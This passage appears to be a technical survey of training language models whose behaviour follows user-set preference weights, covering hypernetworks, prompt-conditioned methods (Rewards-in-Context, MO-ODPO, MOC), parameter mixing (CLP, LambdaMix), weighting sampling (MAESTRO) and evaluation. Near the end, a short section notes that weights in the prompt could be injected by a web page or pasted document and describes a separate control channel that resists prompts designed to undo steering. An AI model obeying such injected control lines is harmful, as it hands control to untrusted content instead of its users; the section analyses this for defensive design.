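The conditioning network computes the scale and shift from w. *Conditioned-U-Net* (2019), a network for separating sound sources, can use a separate scale and shift for each feature map in a layer or a single pair for the whole layer. With separate pairs, a layer with 256 feature maps needs only 512 numbers, whereas an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution between two such layers has about 590,000 parameters. *FiLM* (2017), which introduced the method, used it to answer questions about images and found that scaling matters more than shifting. Fixing every scale at 1 lowered accuracy by 1.5%, while removing the shifts lowered it by 0.5%. Allowing only positive scales also lowered accuracy, because the network could no longer switch a feature off or reverse it.

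Dosovitskiy and Djolonga demonstrated loss-conditional training on image compression, a type of image generator called a β-VAE, and style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. A single compression model covered a wide range of picture quality and file size. The style-transfer network took five loss coefficients as input, one for preserving the photograph's content and four for different aspects of the style. According to Dosovitskiy, changing these coefficients altered how strongly the network stylised the picture and what kinds of elements it added.

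#### Why capacity matters

Training minimises the average loss over the weightings drawn. If the network is flexible enough to fit its output to each weighting separately, this also minimises the loss at every weighting. A less flexible network can do better at some weightings only by doing worse at others.

Suppose a network outputs a single number a, with losses L₁ = 9(a − 1)² and L₂ = a². If L₁ has weight w and L₂ has weight 1 − w, the best output is

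a = 9w / (1 + 8w).

The correct value of a is 0 at w = 0, 0.5 at w = 0.1, 0.9 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1. If the conditioning can only change a linearly with w, a line that is correct at both ends gives 0.1 at w = 0.1 and 0.5 at w = 0.5. Any other line is wrong at one or both ends. So the model needs both enough capacity for the task and a flexible enough link between the preference weights and its behaviour.

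A result from Navon and colleagues gives some reason to expect that a model can learn how the best parameters depend on the weights. They show that near a solution for one weighting, the best parameters change smoothly with the weights, provided that the weighted loss curves in every direction there. The guarantee is local, so it doesn't cover a sudden switch from one kind of solution to another.

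### Pareto hypernetworks

Navon and colleagues trained a Pareto hypernetwork, which takes the weighting as input and outputs every parameter of a second network, the target network. Each training step draws a weighting, generates the target network, measures its losses on a batch of data, and updates only the hypernetwork.

One version minimises the weighted sum. The other aims for the ray that the weights define, using an existing algorithm to combine the gradients at each step. The table compares both versions with separate networks trained on weighted sums, across three problems: classifying two overlapping images, labelling indoor scenes and estimating their depth, and predicting seven robot-arm torques.

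| Problem | Separate networks | Hypernetwork, weighted sum | Hypernetwork, rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST, hypervolume | 2.85 (5 networks) | 2.90 | 2.78 |
| Multi-MNIST, training time | 45 minutes | 12 minutes | 27 minutes |
| NYUv2, hypervolume | 3.550 (5 networks) | 3.546 | 3.589 |
| NYUv2, training time | 2.92 hours | 0.67 hours | 1.04 hours |
| SARCOS, hypervolume | 0.688 (20 networks) | 0.693 | 0.728 |
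| SARCOS, training time | 3.3 hours | 0.2 hours | 0.8 hours |

A hypernetwork can produce a solution for any number of weightings, which helps its hypervolume score. But in many cases it also beat the separate networks at the exact weightings they were trained for. Navon and colleagues attribute this to sharing parameters between weightings.

The method is impractical for large language models because the hypernetwork would be too large. In the basic design, the hypernetwork's last layers compute each target parameter from a list of hidden values, which had 100 entries in the image experiments. That takes about 100 hypernetwork parameters for each target parameter, so a target with 7 billion parameters would need a hypernetwork with about 700 billion.

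Navon and colleagues reduced the hypernetwork's size by chunking, which reuses the same output layers for each part of the target network, with a learned label to identify the part. With chunking, a hypernetwork that generated ResNet18, an image network with 11.4 million parameters, matched the hypervolume of five separate networks with about a fiftieth of their trainable parameters. A 7-billion-parameter language model is 600 times as large as ResNet18, so even with chunking, the hypernetwork would have to generate 14 GB of parameters whenever a user changed the preference weights. It would also have to reproduce everything the language model learned from its original training text, unless it generated only changes to an existing model.

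Researchers working on language models therefore keep the pre-trained model and either add the weighting to the prompt or use it to control a limited set of parameters.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

#### Target scores

Rewards-in-Context, which Rui Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts target scores in the prompt. The developer scores existing responses with each reward model, adds the scores to the prompts, and trains the model to produce those responses. This teaches the model what a response with a given combination of scores looks like. In later rounds, the developer generates new responses, keeps the good ones, and trains the model on them. When a user supplies weights, the program first converts them into target scores.

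The method uses only supervised learning, which is simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning. But the model imitates existing responses, as *One Model for All* points out, so it has no direct way of finding better ones. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that Rewards-in-Context covered a wide range of trade-offs early in training but then stopped improving.

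Controllable preference optimization (CPO), which Yiju Guo and colleagues published in the same year, also puts requested scores in the prompt but trains with a loss similar to DPO's. CPO needs a score on every objective for every response. Gupta and colleagues object that helpfulness and harmlessness labels often come from separate datasets, so a developer would have to collect the missing labels.

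#### Weights with online DPO

Gupta and colleagues put the weights themselves in the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a weighting and round it to one decimal place.
2. Add a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the prompt.
3. Generate two responses.
4. Score both with every reward model, leaving out the added line, and compute the weighted sums.
5. Treat the response with the higher sum as the chosen one and apply the DPO loss.

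Because the reward models supply the labels, the developer doesn't need comparisons that cover all the objectives. But step 5 discards the size of the gap between the two scores. A response that scores 0.01 higher gets the same label as one that scores 5 higher, and repeated training on the same pair would keep raising its probability. So unlike MODPO, this method doesn't produce the exact best policy for the weighted reward with a KL penalty. With enough training, the model would come closer to always choosing the higher-scoring response, however small the gap, although in practice training stops long before that.

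The experiments used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt. It did not beat only one method outright, which averaged specialists trained with online DPO. The specialists scored higher on the objectives they were trained for, but averaging them gave worse compromises. In comparisons judged by Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than each alternative's, with the smallest lead over reinforcement learning with the weights in the prompt.

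Models trained in different ways can differ greatly in how safely they respond to the same weights in the prompt. One test question asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while the model trained with reinforcement learning suggested making a fake résumé. With 80% on harmlessness, both refused.

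#### Matching rewards to weights

*One Model for All* describes MOC, a method that also writes the weights into the prompt but treats them partly as targets. It maximises the weighted reward and adds a penalty when the average rewards differ too much from the weights. The penalty is based on

average of (mean reward k − weight k)² over the objectives k,

and applies only above a threshold. To balance the penalty against the weighted reward, the program solves a small version of MGDA's problem using advantages, so it needs no separate gradients. This made it possible to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

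The penalty works only if the rewards are on the same scale as the weights, and even then it can discourage improving one objective without hurting the other. At weights (0.8, 0.2), mean rewards of (0.8, 0.2) incur no penalty. If the model's mean rewards improve to (0.8, 0.5), the error rises from 0 to 0.045, and the penalty pushes the second reward back down.

In experiments with Llama models, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context and 6.1 for Rewarded Soups. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's was 10.2, compared with 9.3 and 8.9. MOC also handled weightings not seen in training without an obvious loss of quality. The comparison with models trained separately for fixed weightings is less even, because it sets only five such models against eleven settings of MOC.

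### Mixing parameters during training

Wang and colleagues use the weighting to mix parameters, as Rewarded Soups does, but they train the mixture itself. Their method, Conditioned Language Policy (CLP), begins by making one copy of part of the language model for each reward. The rest of the model has a single, shared set of parameters. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, a weighting w, and a KL weight α.
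2. Average the copies using w. If α is above its minimum, blend the average with the original model.
3. Join the result to the shared parameters, which gives one ordinary language model.
4. Generate responses with this model.
5. Score each response as (1 − α)(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) minus α times the KL penalty.
6. Use a policy gradient to update the shared parameters and all the copies.

Step 6 multiplies the gradient for copy i by wᵢ. Each copy therefore learns mostly from weightings that favour its own reward, and doesn't change when that reward has no weight. The copies also learn from responses that the mixture generates, so they can learn a compromise that separately trained specialists would move away from.

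The user can adjust the strength of the KL penalty after training as well. If α_min is the smallest KL weight used in training, the original model's share of the blend is

(α − α_min) / (α(1 − α_min)).

With α_min = 0.01, doubling α to 0.02 already gives the original model a 51% share. The formula is exact for mixing the logits of ideal models. Wang and colleagues applied it to parameters instead and found that it allowed better control than setting the share equal to α.

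Of the three versions of CLP tested, full-CLP copies the whole model, attention-CLP copies only the attention layers, and logit-CLP copies only the last layer, which turns the network's internal values into token scores.

#### Experiments with T5

The CLP experiments date from 2024 and mostly used T5, a family of models that is very small by current standards. The task was to summarise news articles. One reward measured factual consistency, another measured overlap with a human-written summary, and the third was a learned measure of quality. The first tends to favour short summaries and the other two longer ones.

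With a 220-million-parameter T5, full-CLP and attention-CLP mostly gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups for the same total number of training steps. Putting the weights in the prompt also mostly beat Rewarded Soups, but the results covered only a small part of the Pareto front. With three rewards, Rewarded Soups did best when one reward had all the weight, because it then uses the model trained on that reward alone. Full-CLP did better at every mixed weighting. Attention-CLP came close to full-CLP with a fifth of the extra memory.

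Full-CLP and attention-CLP responded clearly to the weights after 10,000 steps. The prompted model needed 60,000, and even after 90,000 it had a narrower range. With the 60-million-parameter T5, the prompted model's range collapsed to a single point, so changing the weights had practically no effect, but the range was much wider with 770 million parameters.

The summaries of an article about the British DJ Dave Cash illustrate the difference. With 80% of the weight on factual consistency, full-CLP wrote "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast". With 80% on overlap, it added a radio station and a name, but got the name wrong, calling him "Kenny Cash". The prompted model gave the same summary at both weightings and a slightly different one at equal weights. Logit-CLP gave the same summary at all three weightings.

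Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared the 770-million-parameter models' summaries of 2,000 articles, judging them on conciseness or quality, whichever had more weight. Full-CLP's win rate was 11.6 percentage points higher than prompting's and 4.9 points higher than that of Rewarded Soups. Attention-CLP led them by 16.5 and 9.5 points. Logit-CLP did about as well as prompting and 3.1 points worse than Rewarded Soups. The methods ranked in generally the same order in a further test with a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 6,000 steps.

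Adding the weights to the prompt of a full-CLP model slightly widened its range for one pair of rewards and made little difference for another. Wang and colleagues also found that prompting was sensitive to wording and worked best when they repeated each weight five times, as in "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4".

### One small adapter per objective

Full-CLP needs a copy of the model for every objective, which takes a lot of memory at current model sizes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the memory needed. It leaves a layer's parameter matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 if their shared inner dimension, called the rank, is 8.

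Panacea, a 2024 method by Yifan Zhong and colleagues, builds the preference weights into a single adapter. All weightings share most of the adapter's directions. The adapter also has one direction per objective, which Panacea multiplies by that objective's weight. Wang and colleagues describe this as a special case of CLP. Panacea adds very few parameters, but each weight can change a layer in only one direction.

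In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras introduced LambdaMix, which gives each objective its own rank-8 adapter. For two objectives, a layer's parameters are

W(w) = W₀ + 16 × (w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂).

Each training step draws a weighting, mixes the adapters accordingly, and generates eight responses to each prompt. It then normalises each reward within each group of eight, as GDPO does, combines the normalised rewards using the same weights, and updates both adapters. Each adapter learns from both rewards whenever its weight is above zero, so neither specialises in one reward.

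#### LambdaMix's results

Karouzos and Aletras trained four models for helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and tested each at eleven weightings. The table compares LambdaMix with HoE and with putting the weights in the prompt. HoE trains two specialist adapters, then a router that chooses among those two and a merged version of them. The range is the highest average helpfulness score minus the lowest.

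| Model | LambdaMix, hypervolume | Prompting, hypervolume | HoE, hypervolume | LambdaMix, helpfulness range | Prompting, helpfulness range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.784 | 3.74 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 1.11 | 0.42 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, the harmlessness range was 1.98 for LambdaMix and 0.38 for prompting. LambdaMix lost to HoE only on Olmo 3 7B, on both this task and a second one. HoE used three training stages and 96,000 generated responses, compared with one stage and 32,000 responses for LambdaMix. The extra training may have helped most on Olmo, which started with by far the lowest scores.

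In the second task, maths problems with two constraints on each answer, LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on the three Qwen models. On Qwen3.6-27B, as all the weight was moved from the constraints to correctness, accuracy rose at every step, from 47% to 95%, and compliance fell at every step, from 98% to 75%.

The third task was to rewrite comments so that they gave away less about their author while keeping the original wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, standard LambdaMix, which normalises each reward separately, had a hypervolume of 0.386, below both HoE (0.429) and Panacea (0.395). Removing that normalisation raised LambdaMix to 0.438, slightly above HoE, but the same change made the model worse on the other two tasks.

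Answers to individual questions also change less regularly with the weights than the averages do. With all the weight on harmlessness, the Qwen3.5-9B model declined to answer a question about manipulation techniques in marketing, and its harmlessness score was 10.6. At equal weights, it explained the techniques and the score fell to 5.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described another technique, price anchoring, and the score rose to 7.8.

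#### What happens if only one part follows the weights

LambdaMix uses the weights both to mix the adapters and to combine the rewards. Karouzos and Aletras tested each use separately on Qwen3.5-9B by fixing the other at (0.5, 0.5) during training. They then evaluated every version at the same eleven adapter mixtures.

| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
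|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the adapter mixture | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the reward weights | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

If only the mixture varies, training pushes every mixture towards the same balance. If only the reward weights vary, the model has no information about which weighting applies to a response, so it learns an average policy. All four versions had the same architecture, starting values and amount of training, so the comparison is good evidence that the input and the objective have to change together. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks.

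### Whether prompting is enough

Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing parameters gives users more control than prompting, as do Karouzos and Aletras. Gupta and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CLP, prefer prompting because it needs only one set of parameters. MO-ODPO and MOC both responded well to weights in the prompt, as did the 7-billion-parameter model of Lee and colleagues, which answered the hunting question in three different ways. Prompting can clearly work, but it is not yet known whether it still gives users less control than parameter mixing when both methods have enough training.

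The prompt-based studies don't answer this. Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with averages of separately trained specialists, but not with CLP, which trains the mixture. The main comparisons for MOC also leave out CLP.

#### Why prompted models start slowly

A model can easily ignore a few numbers in a prompt. If it does, its average training objective depends only on the average weighting, because a weighted sum is linear in the weights. The best it can do then is learn the policy for that average. In the two-response example from the background section, with β = 1 and an average weighting of (0.5, 0.5), it would give response A 62% of the time to every user. It would earn a higher reward by using the weights in the prompt, but it has to learn to do so during training.

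Mixing parameters makes the preference weights affect the network as soon as the copies or adapters differ. This gives it an early advantage over prompting, but in CLP and LambdaMix it also restricts the parameters to a linear function of the weights. A prompted model can in principle learn any relationship between the weights and its responses, so with enough training and capacity it could match or even outperform parameter mixing.

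#### Problems with the LambdaMix comparison

The large gap on Qwen3.5-9B probably overstates the disadvantage of prompting. LambdaMix had two rank-8 adapters with 13.2 million parameters in total, while the prompted model had one adapter with 6.6 million. Training was also short, at 500 updates and 32,000 responses, and the learning rate of one millionth was low for LoRA. In the T5 experiments, the prompted model became steerable after generating about 1.9 million responses, although those models were far smaller.

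Several other results suggest that LambdaMix simply learned faster. The version in which neither the mixture nor the reward weights varied was barely steerable, yet its hypervolume was 0.820, well above prompting's 0.776. So nearly half of LambdaMix's lead in hypervolume came from something other than training on varied weightings. At equal weights, LambdaMix also beat the GDPO specialist trained only for equal weights, by 5.59 to 5.04 on helpfulness and 8.49 to 7.75 on harmlessness. Panacea, MOC and PRISM were all within 0.026 of the untrained model's hypervolume of 0.685, so they had learned very little.

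The starting values are one possible cause. LambdaMix draws the entries of each A between −0.35 and 0.35. The default in the LoRA software that Karouzos and Aletras used would give values between about −0.016 and 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Larger values in A make each update to B change the model more, much like a higher learning rate. If the other methods used the default, they were at a considerable disadvantage. A mismatch between the scales of the rewards and the weights could also have hurt MOC, since helpfulness scores above 5 are far from any weight between 0 and 1.

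Prompting may also improve with model size. Its harmlessness range grew from 0.15 on Qwen3-4B to 1.21 on Qwen3.6-27B, where it was 72% of LambdaMix's range. But its helpfulness range stayed between 0.30 and 0.48, and the three Qwen models differ in more than size.

#### Serving costs and untrusted text

Gupta and colleagues argue that mixing parameters is expensive to run because each user may need a different mixture. This is a serious problem for full-CLP, but much less so for small adapters. A layer with input x can compute

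W₀x + 16 × (w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x),

so requests with different weights can share the same W₀ and the same adapters. The weights only multiply the adapters' outputs, and the service never has to build a separate model for each user. Prompting is still simpler to deploy, because it works with ordinary serving software.

Prompting has the drawback that the weights share a channel with everything else the model reads, so a web page or pasted document could contain its own line of weights. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem by building a separate control channel into language models from the start of training. One network reads a list of features that should or should not appear in the next stretch of text. A second network writes the text and can read the first network's output but cannot change it. During training, the features describe the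 text that follows, so using them helps the model predict it.

Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or edited activations. It also resisted prompts designed to undo the steering. Castillo and colleagues repeated the test, comparing a 400-million-parameter version with an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same recipe. The version with the separate channel was again easier to steer and more robust.

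The Mancelle models follow semantic features instead of preference weights, and the method requires training a language model from scratch. The results support keeping control signals out of the text, but they don't show that an adapter added later gives the same protection. A hostile prompt can't change the preference weights given to LambdaMix, but it may still change how the model behaves at those weights.

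#### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would train prompting and LambdaMix on the same models and rewards with equal numbers of adapter parameters, for example one rank-16 adapter against two of rank 8. Both would use the same starting values, each would have its own tuned learning rate, and training would continue until neither improved. Plotting the range of each objective against the number of training responses would show whether prompting needs more training or stops improving at a lower level. Repeating this at several sizes within one model family would separate the effect of size from other differences between models. If prompting matched LambdaMix, the main advantages of adapters would be shorter training and keeping the preference weights out of the text.

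## Choosing which weightings to train on

A conditioned model trains on a sample of weightings, and the developer has to decide how often each kind appears. Training usually maximises the average weighted reward over this sample, so a model with limited capacity may get better at common weightings and worse at rare ones.

Lee and colleagues show how an average can hide losses for some weightings. Suppose one group of weightings makes up 10% of the sample, and a change to the model lowers the weighted reward by 1 for that group and raises it by 1 for all the others. The average rises by 0.8, so training favours the change.

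### The Dirichlet distribution

Most methods draw their weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that sum to one. For two objectives with weights w and 1 − w, the symmetric version has a probability density proportional to

w^(α−1) × (1 − w)^(α−1).

The table shows how α changes the sample.

| α | One objective has over 90% of the weight | Both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6 |
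|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

At α = 1, all weightings are equally likely. Smaller values favour the extremes, and larger values favour balanced weightings. Each objective can also have its own α. Values of 8 and 2, for example, give an average weighting of (0.8, 0.2).

Uniform sampling covers extreme weightings poorly when there are many objectives. At α = 1, the chance that one objective has over 90% of the weight is 20% for two objectives, 3% for three and 0.4% for four.

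### Why no single setting works everywhere

Wang and colleagues tried α at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 when training a 3-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Smaller values sometimes made the model more steerable, but with slightly worse trade-offs. In a smaller experiment on news summaries, models that mix parameters behaved much the same at 0.3 and 1.0, while the model with weights in its prompt was sensitive to the choice of α. Wang and colleagues recommend α = 1 as a default and warn that large values can make a model ignore the weights.

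Gupta and colleagues, who put the weights in the prompt, had to tune α for each task. The best value was 1.0 for helpfulness and harmlessness, where small values produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. The best value for Reddit summaries was 0.7, and large values produced nearly the same summaries at every weighting.

Lee and colleagues, who also put the weights in the prompt, compared α values of 0.5, 1 and 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, α = 5 worked best. For humour and helpfulness, it worked worst because the results collapsed into a small part of the front, while α = 0.5 restored the range.

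Part of the explanation may be how strongly the objectives conflict. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two responses only if the objectives disagree about them. At α = 5, about two thirds of the weights lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so training includes few reversals unless the objectives disagree strongly. Lee and colleagues found that two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way 26% of the time for harmlessness and helpfulness, and 36% to 38% of the time for humour and helpfulness. This difference fits the pattern, but it is modest.

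### Covering the range and adapting the sample

Drawing weightings at random can leave parts of the range uncovered, especially in small batches. For two objectives, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2022) divided the range into equal slices and drew one weighting from each slice at every step (*Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks*). This helped on one image classification dataset, but they report that it may hurt on another, where the losses differ in size. For three or more objectives they returned to Dirichlet sampling, because the number of slices grows too quickly with the number of objectives.

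Other methods change the sample of weightings during training. *Evolutionary Preference Sampling for Pareto Set Learning* (2024) uses an evolutionary search for weightings to speed up training. *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* (2024) selects the most useful weightings from each pass through the data and fits a mixture of Dirichlet distributions to them for the next pass.

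A simpler option is a fixed schedule. In LambdaMix, which mixes one adapter per objective, Karouzos and Aletras start with equal weights, (0.5, 0.5), and widen the range during training, so both adapters learn from a balanced objective before they are trained on strong priorities. They took the schedule from PaLoRA, an earlier method for supervised learning. The same schedule could be risky for a model that reads the weights in its prompt, because the model may learn to ignore them while they are constant at the start of training.

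### MAESTRO

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced MAESTRO, which shifts the sample towards the weightings where the model earns the lowest reward. Its objective is

max over models, min over α, of the average weighted reward when w is drawn from Dirichlet(α).

The part of the program that chooses α is called the adversary because it lowers the quantity that the model's training raises. Without limits on α, the adversary could put all the training on the worst weighting and jump to another whenever the worst one changed. MAESTRO therefore keeps each α between 0.001 and 100, so that the sampled weightings always vary somewhat.

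Training starts with every α at 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, each with its own weighting, and generate a response to each.
2. For each objective, convert the rewards to scores between 0 and 1 by comparing each response with the others in the batch.
3. Combine each response's scores using its weights, which gives a total R.
4. Update α.
5. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and train the model on the ordinary weighted reward using PPO.

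For objective i, the update in step 4 is

gᵢ = average of (R − mean R) × (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ)

new αᵢ = αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ),

where η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. If responses with a high weight on objective i tend to have low totals, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ rises. The next sample then gives that objective more weight on average. If balanced weightings have the lowest totals, all the α values rise together and the sample moves towards the centre.

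After the requested percentages, the prompt contains a short description of each objective and an instruction to prioritise those with higher weights. Removing the descriptions reduced the range of behaviour at the extremes.

#### Results

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on two sets of assistant prompts, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on Reddit summaries. The table shows averages over five runs. The first two pairs of objectives use BeaverTails. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a column. The lowest reward is each method's weighted reward at the tested weighting where that method scored lowest. Training hours are for training on harmlessness and helpfulness.

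| Method | Harmless and helpful, hypervolume | Humorous and helpful, hypervolume | Summaries, hypervolume | Harmless and helpful, lowest reward | Humorous and helpful, lowest reward | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | 0.67 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 20.12 |
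| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO also matched or beat separate models trained for each weighting. On summaries, it performed about as well as Bone Soups. The two summary rewards were almost unrelated, so there was little trade-off to learn. When Lee and colleagues replaced the quality reward, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

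The model's ability to follow weights also carried over to a different pair of objectives. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered most of the front for humour and helpfulness when only the text before the prompt changed. Its range was four to five times that of the starting model with the same text.

#### What the adversary contributes

These comparisons don't isolate the adversary's effect, because the methods differ in many other ways. The closest test compares MAESTRO with fixed α values of 0.5, 1 and 5 on HH-RLHF, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. MAESTRO was modestly better than the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, and much better than all of them for humour and helpfulness.

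This is good evidence against those three settings, but the search was coarse. It left out the 0.7 that worked best for Gupta and colleagues on summaries, and any setting that favours one objective. The adversary's practical advantage is that it needs only one run. Its eight extra responses per step increase the number of responses generated by an eighth, while trying five fixed values would take about 45 GPU hours.

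Good sampling may also help little if the starting model is hard to steer. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method of Gupta and colleagues on LLaMA-2-7B, the model barely responded to the weights at any of the three values of α they tried. The method trains the model only on which of two responses has the higher weighted reward. If the starting model rarely produces responses that the objectives rank differently, changing the weights rarely changes which one that is.

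### Hard weightings and low ceilings

MAESTRO treats a low reward as a sign that a weighting needs more training, but the reward may be low because no model could do much better. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and a partly trained model earns the following.

| Weights | Best possible weighted reward | Model's weighted reward | Shortfall |
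|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model's reward is lowest at equal weights, where it can gain only 0.02. It could gain 0.25 at (0.9, 0.1), but this would not raise the minimum reward. An adversary that looks for the lowest reward would therefore concentrate training on equal weights, where the model has less to gain. MAESTRO's limits on α reduce this problem, since some training still goes to other weightings.

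When objectives conflict, the best possible weighted reward is often lowest at a weighting that mixes them. This reward is a convex function of the weights, so halfway between two weightings it is never higher than the average of its values at those two. If each objective can reach about the same maximum on its own, the lowest value falls at a mix rather than at a weighting that puts everything on one objective.

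Lee and colleagues found that weighted rewards were much lower near equal weights than at the extremes. They conclude that the adversary concentrates on trade-offs where the objectives truly conflict. But a perfectly trained model would show the same pattern, so the low rewards don't prove that balanced weightings need more training.

It is also unclear how far the adversary moved α, and Lee and colleagues don't report its values during training. If the adversary had pushed the sampled weightings strongly towards the centre, they would have resembled those from α = 5, which collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO kept a wide front for that pair, so α may have changed only a little, or changed late enough for the model to have learned the extremes first.

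#### What normalisation fixes

Using raw rewards would make the problem worse. Adding 10 to every helpfulness reward leaves the best policy at each weighting unchanged, but it raises the weighted reward by 10 times the helpfulness weight. The adversary would then move towards weightings with little helpfulness just because of the added constant. MAESTRO avoids this in step 2 by comparing responses within a batch, which removes any constant and limits the effect of large scales. Rescaling each reward by its known range gave similar fronts.

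Neither kind of normalisation removes the difference in ceilings. In the three-response example, a perfect model tested once at each weighting in the table scores (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1), in that order. MAESTRO's formula turns these scores into totals of 0.63, 0.52 and 0.63. Both α values rise from 1 to about 1.001, although the model has nothing left to learn. The change is tiny, but such changes can add up over the roughly 470 steps in one pass through the BeaverTails prompts, and gaps between learned rewards are often larger than in this example.

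A better signal would be the shortfall from the best possible reward. The best possible reward is unknown, but a developer can get a lower bound on it without more training by scoring the responses generated for each weighting under every other weighting. If the responses generated for (0.8, 0.2) score higher at equal weights than those generated for equal weights, the model is certainly falling short at equal weights. This test misses weaknesses that appear at every weighting. Finding those requires comparing the model with separately trained ones.

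### A continuous range or a few fixed levels

A developer can also restrict training to a few values of each weight. Gupta and colleagues round each weight to one decimal place, which leaves eleven weightings for two objectives. At α = 1, rounding makes weights of 0 and 1 each appear 5% of the time and the other nine values 10% each, because the ranges that round to 0 and 1 are half as wide as the others. Without rounding, a weight of exactly 0 or 1 practically never appears, although users may well ask for one. Panacea therefore samples the extremes more often.

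The choice matters most for models that receive the weights as text. With 30,000 training prompts and even sampling, most of eleven levels appear about 3,000 times each, but most whole percentages appear only about 300 times each. The model also has to learn that 37% should give a result between those for 30% and 40%. In a model that mixes parameters, the weight is a multiplier, so nearby weights automatically give similar parameters.

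Training over a range can help even when the user needs only one setting. In *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on pairs of classes in which one class was rare. Some models trained with a single value of a loss setting, while others took the value as an input and trained on a continuous range from 0 to 3. On all 45 pairs tested, the models trained on the range separated the classes better on average. Changing the input after training hardly affected how well they did so, so the benefit did not come from users choosing a better value.

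For an assistant with a few presets, fixed levels are simpler. Each level gets more training data than it would in a continuous range, and the developer can test every setting that users will see. The levels can be unevenly spaced, which is useful because behaviour often changes abruptly over a narrow range of weights. A developer could first train on a continuous range, find where the responses change, and choose levels on either side. A continuous range makes more sense when users need fine adjustments or when there are too many objectives to list every useful combination.

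## Testing whether the model follows the weights

To test whether a conditioned model follows its preference weights, a developer has to run the same prompts through it at many weightings and see how the responses change. A high average reward in training doesn't show this, because a model that gives the same good compromise at every weighting can also get a high average reward.

### A test procedure

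For two objectives, a thorough test has five steps:

1. Set aside prompts that the model has not seen in training. Include some where the objectives conflict and some everyday ones where they shouldn't.
2. Generate a response to every prompt at eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.
3. Score each response on both objectives, using the reward models from training and at least one other scorer. Also measure traits that the weights should leave alone, such as factual accuracy or formality.
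4. Train specialists at some of the same weightings, such as 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 on the first objective, and score them on the same prompts.
5. Repeat the training and the test with several random seeds.

Comparing the specialists shows how much change is possible. If they barely differ, there is little to trade off between the objectives, and a conditioned model that barely responds to its weights may be working correctly.

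Lee and colleagues tested 11 weightings and trained a specialist for each. For three objectives, they tested 13 weightings, spread over the corners, edges and interior of the range. On Reddit summaries, their method, MAESTRO, beat Bone Soups by only 0.008 in average hypervolume over five seeds. MAESTRO's standard deviation between seeds was 0.111, so either method could easily have come first in a single run.

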